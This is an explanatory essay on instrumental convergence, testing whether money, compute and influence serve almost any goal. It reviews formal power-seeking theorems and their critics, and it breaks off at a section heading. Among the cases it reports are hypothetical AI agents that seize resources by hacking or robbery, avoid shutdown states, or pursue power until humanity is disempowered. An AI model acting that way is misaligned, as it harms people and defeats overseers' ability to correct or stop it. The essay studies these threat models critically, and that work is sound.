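# Whether money, compute and influence serve almost any goal

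## The claim that resources help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Resources are the standard example, since an agent will probably do better with more money, computing capacity and influence over others, whatever its aims. The thesis developed in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, where people use it to predict what a machine will do when nobody knows its goals.

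Money, compute and influence seem to help even agents whose aims have nothing in common, though the agents use them in almost entirely different ways. For example, one agent might want to compute as many decimal digits of pi as it can, while another wants a particular forest to stay standing. The first can use money to rent more chips, run its algorithm on them for longer, and use influence over a planning authority to get permission for a data centre. The second can buy land and pay wardens, use computers to search satellite images for fires and illegal felling, and lobby for legal protection.

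A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses the example of a donor who gives money to improve poor people's lives. The donor would stop giving on learning that the money did no good, so the better lives were the final goal and the donation was only a means. *Generic means* are things useful for many different final goals, here chiefly money, influence (the ability to change what other people or institutions do) and compute (chips, and the power and time to run them). *Fungibility* is how easily a means can be exchanged for other means, or moved from one purpose to another, without loss. Money is very fungible, much more so than a minister's gratitude for a particular favour.

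The *conversion rate* is how much progress toward a given goal an agent gets from one more unit of a means. It depends on both the means and the goal, and it can change as the agent gains resources. For the pi agent, the conversion rate of compute stays high for a long time, because with the best known algorithms, doubling the operations gives a little less than twice as many digits. But once the forest agent can check every satellite image on the day it arrives, another thousand chips do very little for the trees.

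### The two theses behind the claim

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In this sense, a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about the decimals of pi. He allows some small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones people will build. Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that his wording invites a slide from "few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible"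 to "all pairings are about equally likely", though the first claim gives no support to the second.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to make some of an agent's behavior predictable even though final goals can vary widely. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already called such aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word, remarking that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim among humans but nobody has a drive to do it.

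Omohundro argues that all computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). He concludes, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," a sentence quoted from the paper in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that an agent seeking these resources has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires the subgoals of getting both, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks.

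Bostrom attaches more conditions to the claim. People gather far more than they need to live on, largely for social reasons such as status, mates and friends. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would also have reason to gather more than a modest amount, even without those motives. The value of resources depends on what technology can do with them, and mature technology could process matter and energy to serve almost any goal. Getting more would also take far less effort once self-reproducing space probes existed, since one successful launch would start a self-sustaining expansion. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan its affairs better. But agents that lack easy ways of acquiring or converting resources, or that compete with others of similar power, may often find that gathering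 more is not worth the effort.

Both arguments concern physical resources, but later writers have added others. AISafety.info includes money, influence and information, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives money, energy and compute as examples of all-purpose resources. Adding these is natural, but it changes the argument. Every physical process uses matter and energy regardless of what anyone thinks, while money works only if somebody will accept it and influence only if somebody will listen. Compute is an intermediate case because it is physical hardware but is good for just one kind of work. The premise that every action uses energy therefore supports the case for energy directly, but supports the case for money only through a market.

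### What would follow if generic means convert well

If money, compute and influence can be converted efficiently into progress on most goals, then skill at gathering them is a competence that does not depend on the goal. An agent could learn to trade, negotiate and run data centres before receiving its final goal, and little of that learning would be wasted.

The machinery of planning also carries over from one goal to another. A planner proposes courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results. Only the scoring has to change when the goal changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrates this with aliens who offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip humans produce. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many paperclips, although nobody cares about paperclips as such. That seems right,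 and it is good evidence that planning skill is useful for many goals. But the example doesn't show that money is, because people in it make paperclips to get money, and the claim about resources is that money helps achieve other goals.

In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) argues that if nothing were useful for more than one purpose, there would be nothing general for an intelligence to be good at. A commenter on the post, leogao, concluded that attempts to make AI safe by removing instrumental convergence will mostly fail, because they would also remove the AI's usefulness.

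### Four steps from gathering to progress

The argument from "resources help" to "an agent good at gathering them is good at pursuing almost anything" has to pass through four steps. The agent must gain the means at an acceptable cost, exchange them for the specific inputs its goal needs, turn those inputs into progress, and leave the goal intact on the way. A little arithmetic shows how they combine. For each hour the agent spends gathering,

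net progress = *a* × *b* × *c* − *d*,

where *a* is the amount of the means it gains, *b* the inputs that each unit of the means fetches, *c* the progress that each unit of input brings, and *d* the harm that the gathering does to the goal. The conversion rate is *b* × *c*.

Suppose the forest agent earns $500 an hour and land in the forest costs $5,000 a hectare. Each hectare it buys saves only 0.8 hectares of forest, because loggers shift some of their felling to plots it does not own. An hour of earning then saves 0.08 hectares. If an hour on patrol would save 0.1 hectares, the agent should patrol instead. If the landowner refuses to sell, *b* is zero and earning more money will not help. If the agent earns its $500 by felling a tenth of a hectare of the same forest, each hour of earning causes a net loss of 0.02 hectares.

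In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's strongest objection concerns what it takes to acquire resources. He separates two claims in Bostrom's formulation: that resources would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might fail anyway. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard anything, because hoarding delays the milk. Arbital, which generally supports the convergence thesis, makes a related point with air tickets. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get the traveller there, but so would paying someone else $400. A strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not only better than doing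 nothing.

Defenders sometimes answer that a superintelligence would face much lower costs than people do. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis rules out. This reply is sound for costs such as boredom or guilt, but it seems weaker for costs in energy or machine time. An agent that uses one joule to get ten is better placed to pursue nearly any goal that can wait. The milk agent is an awkward case because its goal cannot wait.

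Human behaviour provides some evidence about this claim, but it is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in *AI prediction case study 5* that many people reject high-powered careers, which is odd if nearly every goal favours accumulating resources. One reader objected to a related example in the paper, about people who sacrifice mental ability for pleasure. The reader argued that the theory predicts people will give up a means to get an end, just as spending one's savings on a trip to Tahiti is consistent with earning money in order to spend it. This objection works for people who accumulate resources and later use them, but it is weaker for people who never tried to accumulate them.

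Bostrom's appeal to mature technology is meant to ensure that an agent can exchange its resources for what it wants. An agent that can rearrange matter at will doesn't need a seller, but one with money has to find someone who owns what it needs and is willing to sell it. The forest agent needs one particular plot of land.

Omohundro's chess robot has trouble turning its resources into progress once it has them. Its money can buy books and tutors, but chess programs now play far better than any human, so a tutor has almost nothing to teach a strong one. More compute would make the robot stronger, but if it already wins nearly every game, greater strength adds few wins. It lacks good opponents, and those are in limited supply.

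Gathering resources can also damage the goal they are meant to serve. Arbital notes that an agent that values one particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even if the timber would help with most other goals. Omohundro describes a subtler case, in which a system is so poor that it accepts payment to change its own goals to promote a marketer's products. The system gets the money, but its goals have partly changed by the time it spends it.

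### How strong a claim?

The claim that resources help with almost any goal can mean that some resources help with most goals, that more resources always help, or that resources help all goals about equally. People often use evidence for the first, more modest claim to support the other two.

That some resources help with most goals is close to common sense. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel sometimes. It is harder to say what counts as "most". Arbital offers a rough test. Take every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keep those that could serve as workable utility functions (rules that give each outcome a number for how good it is), and call a strategy convergent if it looks as though the best plans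 for at least 90% of them would use it. Arbital calls the threshold arbitrary, and nobody runs the count, so the verdict rests on intuition, which later power-seeking theorems try to replace with proof. Armstrong and his co-authors think Omohundro provides strong evidence that an AI of generic design *could* come to seek resources, but that further assumptions are needed to show it very likely *would*, for instance that its motives differ from those of the many humans who don't seek them.

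The claim that more resources *always* help is much stronger, and the motorists do not support it, since a driver going to the next village has no use for a second tank of fuel. According to Arbital, an agent would use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were another plan that used one more joule and had a higher expected utility. A surprising number of goals seem to meet this condition. An agent that wants a single button to stay pressed could use the mass of another star to build fortifications and raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Bostrom gives a similar example of an agent that is asked for just 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to recheck the count. But he says this holds only if gathering resources has no relevant drawback and the agent has nothing better to do. A gain of one part in ten thousand satisfies Arbital's condition,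 but a small drawback is enough to cancel that gain. Arbital also exempts agents that have bounded tasks and a penalty for side effects. Tarsney, who is sympathetic to the thesis, says that the assumption that generic resources help with *any* end "involves quite a bit of idealization".

Using an agent's skill at gathering resources to measure its skill at pursuing whatever goal it has requires something close to the assumption that *resources help all goals about equally*. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom makes that claim. If both of the opening agents had a hundred times more of every resource, the pi agent would compute nearly a hundred times as many digits, but the forest agent may already have had enough to protect the whole forest. Comparing their gains requires a common scale for digits and trees, such as the share of the distance each agent has covered between doing nothing and the best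 outcome open to it. The choice of scale can change which goal appears to gain more. John Rawls faced a similar problem in political philosophy, where critics doubted that his "all-purpose means" were equally useful for every plan of life.

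## What formal models prove about resources and unknown goals

Nobody can run Arbital's count of the best plans for most goals, so several researchers have turned to proofs. They describe an agent and its surroundings mathematically, leave the agent's final goal open, and work out which choices are best for most or all of the goals it could have. The proofs are short and uncontroversial. Their assumptions matter more, because a model that assumes resources convert freely cannot also be evidence that they do.

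### Pooled resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to show that a rational agent will take resources even from places it doesn't care about. Their model universe is divided into *regions*, each in some state. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores. It is *indifferent* to a region if all of that region's states get the same score.

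The agent holds a pool of resources. At each step it divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and the resources it puts in a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources, return them to the pool or add new ones to it. "Resource" has a very broad meaning here. Technology counts because it makes available actions that replace some resources with others, and the prerequisites for travel to a distant region count too.

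An action is *null* if it brings in no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that pays for itself: it may need resources to get going, but it uses none of them up, and at least one of its steps is not null. (Their illustration is building solar panels, which fits the idea better than the definition. The definition requires every single step to return what went into it, so the panels qualify only if the whole project counts as one step.)

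Theorem 2 concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions while taking no new resources out of this one. Suppose some plan for the other regions would score more than *u*, and a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources that plan needs without tying up any that it is using. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources out of the region. This is because a strategy that takes none scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the region's own score is the same whatever happens to it, so combining the better plan with the cheap lunch gives a higher total score.

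Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region. The conclusion still holds if the better plan beats *u* by more than Δ, the largest difference in score between any two states of the region. Δ is the most the agent could lose by wrecking the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or back, uses one unit. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted total of 1s across all regions.

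A six-bit example illustrates both theorems. The home region is 0 0 0, with weight 1, and the far region is 1 0 1, with weight *w*. Suppose first that *w* is zero. If the agent leaves the far region alone, its best score is 1, which it gets by burning one home bit and using the energy to flip another. If it burns all three far bits, it can flip all three home bits and score 3. Since 3 is more than 1, Theorem 2 applies, and in this case every optimal strategy burns all three far bits.

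Now suppose the agent gives the far region some weight *w*. The most it could lose there is 3*w*, so by Theorem 3 it will still take something as long as 3 is greater than 1 + 3*w*, which holds for any weight below two thirds. Working through the options shows that below a half, the agent burns all three far bits. Between a half and 1, it keeps the two far 1s and burns only the 0. Above 1, it burns a home bit to turn the far region into 1 1 1, so the region's original 1 0 1 does not survive at any weight.

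Fungibility enters the model in two places. The first is the resource pool, where a unit from any region can go to any other without a fee, a delay or a buyer, and the agent can keep whatever it doesn't use without penalty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action, so they "are never detrimental". The second is a premise of Theorem 2, which requires the cheap lunch to supply the very resources that the better plan needs, because a resource that can be sent to a region may still be useless there. In the Bit Universe the premise holds automatically, since one kind of energy flips any bit anywhere. Suppose instead that far bits gave off red energy and home bits responded only to blue. The agent could fill its pool with red energy and still be unable to flip a single bit at home, so it would have no reason to burn anything.

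The theorem shows that an agent will gather resources that its goal can use, if gathering them uses up little enough of what it already has. Whether money, compute or influence are such resources for most goals is an empirical question, and the model takes the answer as an input. Energy plausibly is one. To argue that a powerful agent would not ignore the Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million more in living matter. Compute is harder to represent in the model, and requires a device such as letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it has acquired certain resources. Influence is the hardest to represent, because other agents appear only as features of a region whose responses the agent can already predict.

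### Power as average attainable value

Another group of results leaves resources out and looks at options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). There is a finite set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and since a reward function stands for a goal, they measure power by averaging over reward functions:

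power of *s* = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it followed the best policy for the reward function *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

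Suppose every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the better of two numbers, and its power is 2/3. With three such states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Each further option adds less power than the one before.

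The main results concern what optimal agents *tend* to do, in a technical sense. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. One action tends to be optimal, compared with another, if for every reward function at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. For example, suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor to one room, and the right door opens onto a corridor to a choice of two. The agent will stay for good in whichever room it enters, and it maximises its long-run average reward, so the corridors don't matter. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be placed in the three rooms in six ways. The left door is better in the two where its room holds the 3, and the right door is better in the other four.

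Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the agent can reach each set only through that action, then the action with more futures tends to be optimal. Under similar conditions, it also tends to lead to more power. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that never changes, and Turner and colleagues show that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid ending up in any one such state, because many other endings are available. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid the ghosts, including some that look nothing like the game's own score.

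The theorems do not mention resources. They treat a state as a point with arrows leading out of it. If the agent has a million dollars in one state and nothing in another, the rich state has more power only if the agent can reach more states from it. Leaving the million in the room on the left changes nothing, because the agent cannot use it to go anywhere. If the money could unlock ten more rooms, it would add power, but only because the person who drew the arrows had already assumed that money unlocks rooms. The paper therefore presents the step to resources as a conjecture. "Extrapolating from our results", Turner and colleagues write, they expect that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also state that their results do not show mathematically that superintelligent agents will seek power.

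Moving to a state with more power is not always the best choice for most goals. The paper's appendix describes a small environment where going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. The northern state gives access to every worthwhile long-run ending that the other does, and more. Yet north-east is the better move for two thirds of reward functions, because going north first is a detour. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it even if most would be better served by another route. Similarly, acquiring a fortune may increase what an agent could achieve on average and still be a detour for most of its possible goals.

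In another appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of power for agents that cannot find the best policy. They do so because some policy would have any given reader pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Their worked example has a state with an astronomical number of actions, two of which lead somewhere new. Three agents in that state have the same options and differ only in how well they can use them. An agent that chooses at random gets the average of one reward draw, one that knows about everything except those two actions gets the best of three draws, and one that knows everything gets the best of five. With rewards between 0 and 1, the results are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6.

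### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that depends less on the details of an environment. His agent moves through a decision tree in which some forks are its own choices and others are chance events. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a *lottery*. The agent's power in a situation is the set of lotteries available to it. It always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

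Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing the agent's utilities at random under three conditions. The draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally.

One situation beats another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. By Proposition 1, an agent with random utilities is then more likely than not to choose the larger set. It cannot lose by doing so, because its favourite lottery from the smaller set is still available, and it may gain. An agent can mix strategies by tossing a coin, so the set of available lotteries has no dents or holes. For any point outside such a set, there is a flat surface with the point on one side and the whole set on the other. This surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks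 the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Utility functions close to this one also rank the extra lottery above the rest, so there is a positive probability of drawing an agent that strictly prefers the larger set. All other agents are at worst indifferent and toss a coin.

*Interiority* is more demanding, because the larger set must surround the smaller one with room to spare in every direction. By Proposition 2, an agent with random utilities will then choose the larger set with probability 1. Its favourite lottery in the smaller set has room all around it, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still be inside the larger set. It prefers this new lottery to every lottery in the smaller set.

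Suppose exactly one of three things will happen: the forest is still standing in a century, a computer reaches a record number of digits of pi, or a certain football club wins the league. A poor agent can't influence the outcome, and each has a one-third chance. A tool that lets the agent move five percentage points from football to pi satisfies inclusion, but the agent benefits only if it prefers pi to football. A resource that lets it move five points from any outcome to any other satisfies interiority, and every agent with a preference among the outcomes benefits. Tarsney treats money, energy and compute as resources of this second kind, and admits that this is an idealisation. If the forest's owner won't sell, money might move probability freely except that it can never raise the forest's chances. The poor agent's lottery is then on the edge of the larger set, so interiority fails. Inclusion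 still holds, but an agent that cares only about the forest doesn't benefit from having money.

Neither proposition specifies the size of the gain. Proposition 2 covers a resource that moves five points as well as one that moves five millionths of a point. An agent will accept a small enough risk to get either, but the proof does not contain the quantities that determine how small the risk must be or when gathering more stops being worthwhile. Proposition 2 shows that the conversion rate is above zero for every goal, given a resource that already works in every direction.

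Most real options aren't nested like this, since taking one usually closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney loosens the requirement by allowing outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do. If a relabelled copy of the smaller set fits entirely inside the larger one, random agents are still more likely than not to choose the larger set. But he also proves (Proposition 5) that no complete ranking of situations by power predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose.

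The proof is a single example, which is easy to follow with ten outcomes. An agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and gives the other nine a probability of 1/9 each. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to 1/4 and gives the other nine 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Vetoing the bad outcome gives this agent an expected utility of 1, while the boost gives it only 11/12 because the bad outcome still has a 1/12 chance. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost. Most agents will therefore choose the veto if nearly all are easily pleased, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. The three conditions on the random draw allow both populations, so neither option can be ranked first for both.

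This matters to anyone who hopes to measure an agent's power by a single number. Protection against one disaster and a better chance of one great success are both power in the ordinary sense, and which is greater depends on what the agent wants.

The difficulty does not arise with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because every lottery is then available and no agent could do better in another position. It nearly disappears with near-absolute power. Suppose the agent can give any of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.99, with the other 0.01 spread evenly over the rest. The hard-to-please agent now gets 0.99 instead of 1/4. The easily pleased agent gets about 0.999, a thousandth less than it would get with the veto. Tarsney concludes that arguments from convergence are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-total control. They have much less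 predictive value in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out alternatives such as a quiet private life.

One person can have power in this sense without anyone else having less. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza, each willing to go along with whatever toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order, but only because the others would defer, and would lose that absolute power if another friend developed a strong dislike of mushrooms.

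### From valuable to worth pursuing

Gallow distinguishes between a means being valuable and its pursuit being rational, and this distinction matters more for some of these results than for others. Propositions 1 and 2 compare situations that the agent can have without giving anything up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do account for what the agent gives up, but only in resources and in the state of the regions. Gallow asks directly what an agent would choose to do. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, so that on average every possible world satisfies her equally well, departures above and below the average are equally likely, and her desire for one world carries no information about her desire for another. He then proves that, for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

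With three or more acts, some differences appear. Gallow shows that if the strengths of Sia's desires also follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with one certain result varies widely from one set of desires to another, while that of an act with many possible results varies less because it is an average over them. The act with the highest expected utility is more likely to be one whose expected utility varies widely. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that this effect favours gathering resources, and it may even count against developing new technology, because the results are hard to predict.

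Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping choices open. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the offers end once she takes one. Nine of the ten plans that end with a prize begin by waiting, so if she settles on a complete plan at the start, she will very probably wait. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking resources or even survival. His counterexample is a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which Sia, if she survives, faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more choices open, so all else being equal she is more likely to play.

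Defenders of convergence can answer part of this well. Nothing in these examples functions as a resource, and the theorem about pairs of acts does not address the question when each act is a long plan. For example, an agent might have ten moves to bring a marker from zero on a line to a target, which is a whole number from −18 to +18. As in Gallow's theorem, any two targets are equally likely to be the one it wants. An ordinary move shifts the marker by at most one place. But the agent can use its first move to fit a better motor, which lets each of the other nine moves shift the marker by up to two places. Of the 37 targets, 16 are more than ten places away, and the agent can reach those only with the motor. It can reach the other 21 with or without it, so no target gives the agent a reason to skip the motor.

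So the theorem about pairs does not refute convergence on resources, but the example shows how much a defender of convergence has to assume. The motor works equally well in both directions, which is interiority again. Even so, it is no help in reaching more than half of the targets. If fitting the motor took six moves instead of one, the remaining four would carry the marker at most eight places, and no target would justify fitting it.

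Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis much as Gallow does, into *Goal Realization* (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and *Goal Pursuit* (a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things). He adds *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that the agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

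Unlike becoming a billionaire, the robbery is quick and assumed to be safe, so only his other values stop him. In Theorem 3, these values make Δ large. An aversion to gaining power would have a similar effect. The theorem cannot provide a reason to think that Δ is small in the agents people will actually build, and Thorstad seems right that an argument for this is missing.

He finds the same gap between what Turner and colleagues prove and what they conjecture about resources. Keeping options open may not require taking as much as possible, because taking everything may close options too, for instance by leaving fewer other agents to deal with. If power is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, then agents seek power by definition, but so would an agent whose goal is to save the whales, and it need not disempower anybody to get it.

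His sharpest objection is to counting states. He adds a third door to the example with the rooms. It leads to *Dreamland*, a network of states, all connected to one another, where the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has a hundred states, and the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the 103 places where the agent could settle, the third door is the best choice 100 times out of 103. By the reasoning that was supposed to show that agents resist shutdown, most agents would then choose to count sheep. If they would, the danger is easy to remedy. If they would not, because any sensible agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents value, and the fact that shutdown is only one state is also a poor reason to expect agents to resist it.

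The objection also applies to money. An agent locked in a vault with an account it can set to any of a million balances has a million possible states but nothing to spend the money on. A model that counted each balance as a separate option would rate this agent as very powerful. Inclusion and interiority avoid this problem because they compare the actual lotteries rather than relabelled copies, and a hundred ways of counting sheep do not include any way of being in one of the rooms. However, neither relation ranks Dreamland against the rooms.

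Thorstad has a related objection to rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers is a valid rearrangement, but it does not show that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that far more rearrangements favour a crime, but it does not make a crime more likely. Turner and colleagues anticipate some of this. They present their results as what to expect in the absence of other information, and they accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that "most goals" refers to most of a mathematical collection, and the goals people give to machines may be a very unrepresentative sample of it.

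Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* attacks an even earlier assumption, that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin grants that this is intuitive, since an agent with no direct use for more energy can trade it for jewels, and then trade the jewels for what it needs, but notes that this supposes the surplus will be exchangeable. Promoting a goal presumably means making it more probable, so the claim also needs a baseline against which to compare that probability.

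Doing nothing can promote a goal, as when an applicant will get a job so long as he doesn't pester the department. Accounts that compare an action with doing nothing can't allow for this. Other accounts compare the goal's probability given the action with its probability beforehand. Sharadin describes an academic who will probably publish regularly (88%), may publish sporadically (10%) and might never publish (2%). His chances of tenure in the three cases are 95%, 75% and 0.1%, or about 91% overall. Publishing sporadically would lower his chances from 91% to 75%, so by this standard it works against his goal, even though it is far better than not publishing. Among accounts based on probability, Sharadin favours one that compares an action with a specific alternative. Publishing sporadically then promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

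On Sharadin's view, the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until it specifies an alternative. This doesn't undermine the theorems, because they include a comparison: Proposition 2 compares a larger set of lotteries with a smaller one inside it, and Theorem 2 compares taking resources from a region with taking none. But it limits what can be inferred from them, because an agent's real alternative to gathering resources is usually to use what it already has, not to go without and otherwise carry on as before. If a forest agent saves more trees by patrolling than by earning, then earning promotes its goal compared with standing idle, but not compared with patrolling.

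## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and when to stop gathering

An agent with resources can use them now or keep gathering more. The better choice depends on how much the next unit would help, and each unit usually helps less as the agent gets richer.

The value of another unit of resources sometimes falls because it brings less progress, as when the forest agent buys more chips although it can already check every satellite image. It can also fall because further progress matters less. If an agent digs wells for a village, the tenth well may cost no more than the first, but by then everyone has enough water. If *p*(*r*) is the progress that *r* units of resources bring, and *u*(*p*) is how much the agent values that progress, one more unit is worth about *u*′(*p*) × *p*′(*r*), where *p*′(*r*) alone is the conversion rate.

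When resources convert into progress at a lower rate, an hour of gathering produces less progress, so the agent has more reason to spend that hour on something else. But an agent with a single goal and no risks to consider will keep gathering as before if only the value of extra progress falls, because it still prefers more progress to less.

Diminishing returns affect the agent's choices once it also wants something else or has something to lose. Suppose a venture has a 60% chance of doubling the agent's progress and a 40% chance of wiping it out. If the agent's utility is proportional to its progress, its expected utility from the venture is 1.2 times its current utility, so it accepts. If its utility is the square root of its progress, the expected utility is only about 0.85 times its current utility, so it declines.

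### One scarce input limits the others

The conversion rate often falls because progress needs several inputs and the agent is gathering only one of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists' standard production function for two equally important inputs, *x* and *y*, is

output = (½*x*^ρ + ½*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

(At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit, the square root of *x* × *y*, takes its place.) Suppose *y* stays at 1 while the agent raises *x* from 1 to 10 and then to 100. Output changes as follows:

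| Elasticity σ | *x* = 1 | *x* = 10 | *x* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying the first input by 100 doesn't quite double output. The conversion rate falls from 1/2 to about 1/60 when *x* reaches 10 and 1/5,000 when it reaches 100. At an elasticity of 2, returns still diminish, but the conversion rate never drops below 1/4 and output can grow without limit. So diminishing returns alone don't make gathering pointless.

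When the elasticity is 0, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, an online essay, gives the example of a medieval bookmaker who needs 12 sheepskins and 30 days of copying for each book. With only 12 sheepskins, thousands of extra hours of copying will not produce a second book.

If an agent is rich in one means, whatever it lacks becomes very valuable. When σ is 0.5, *x* is 100 and *y* is 1, a little more *y* adds ten thousand times as much output as the same amount of extra *x*. If the agent could trade *x* for *y* one for one, it would end up with 50.5 of each, and its output would rise from 1.98 to 50.5. A low elasticity is therefore an obstacle only when some input, such as the knowledge that the essay's title refers to, is hard to buy at a reasonable price.

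In research, the elasticity seems to be low. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones cites earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields that imply an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. The estimates come from differences in the people who did the research, not in the machines, so they are indirect evidence about compute. Jones also suggests checking whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better at an important research task. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones making a similar observation, that a modern desk holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best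 computers of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive.

### Weak links in an economy

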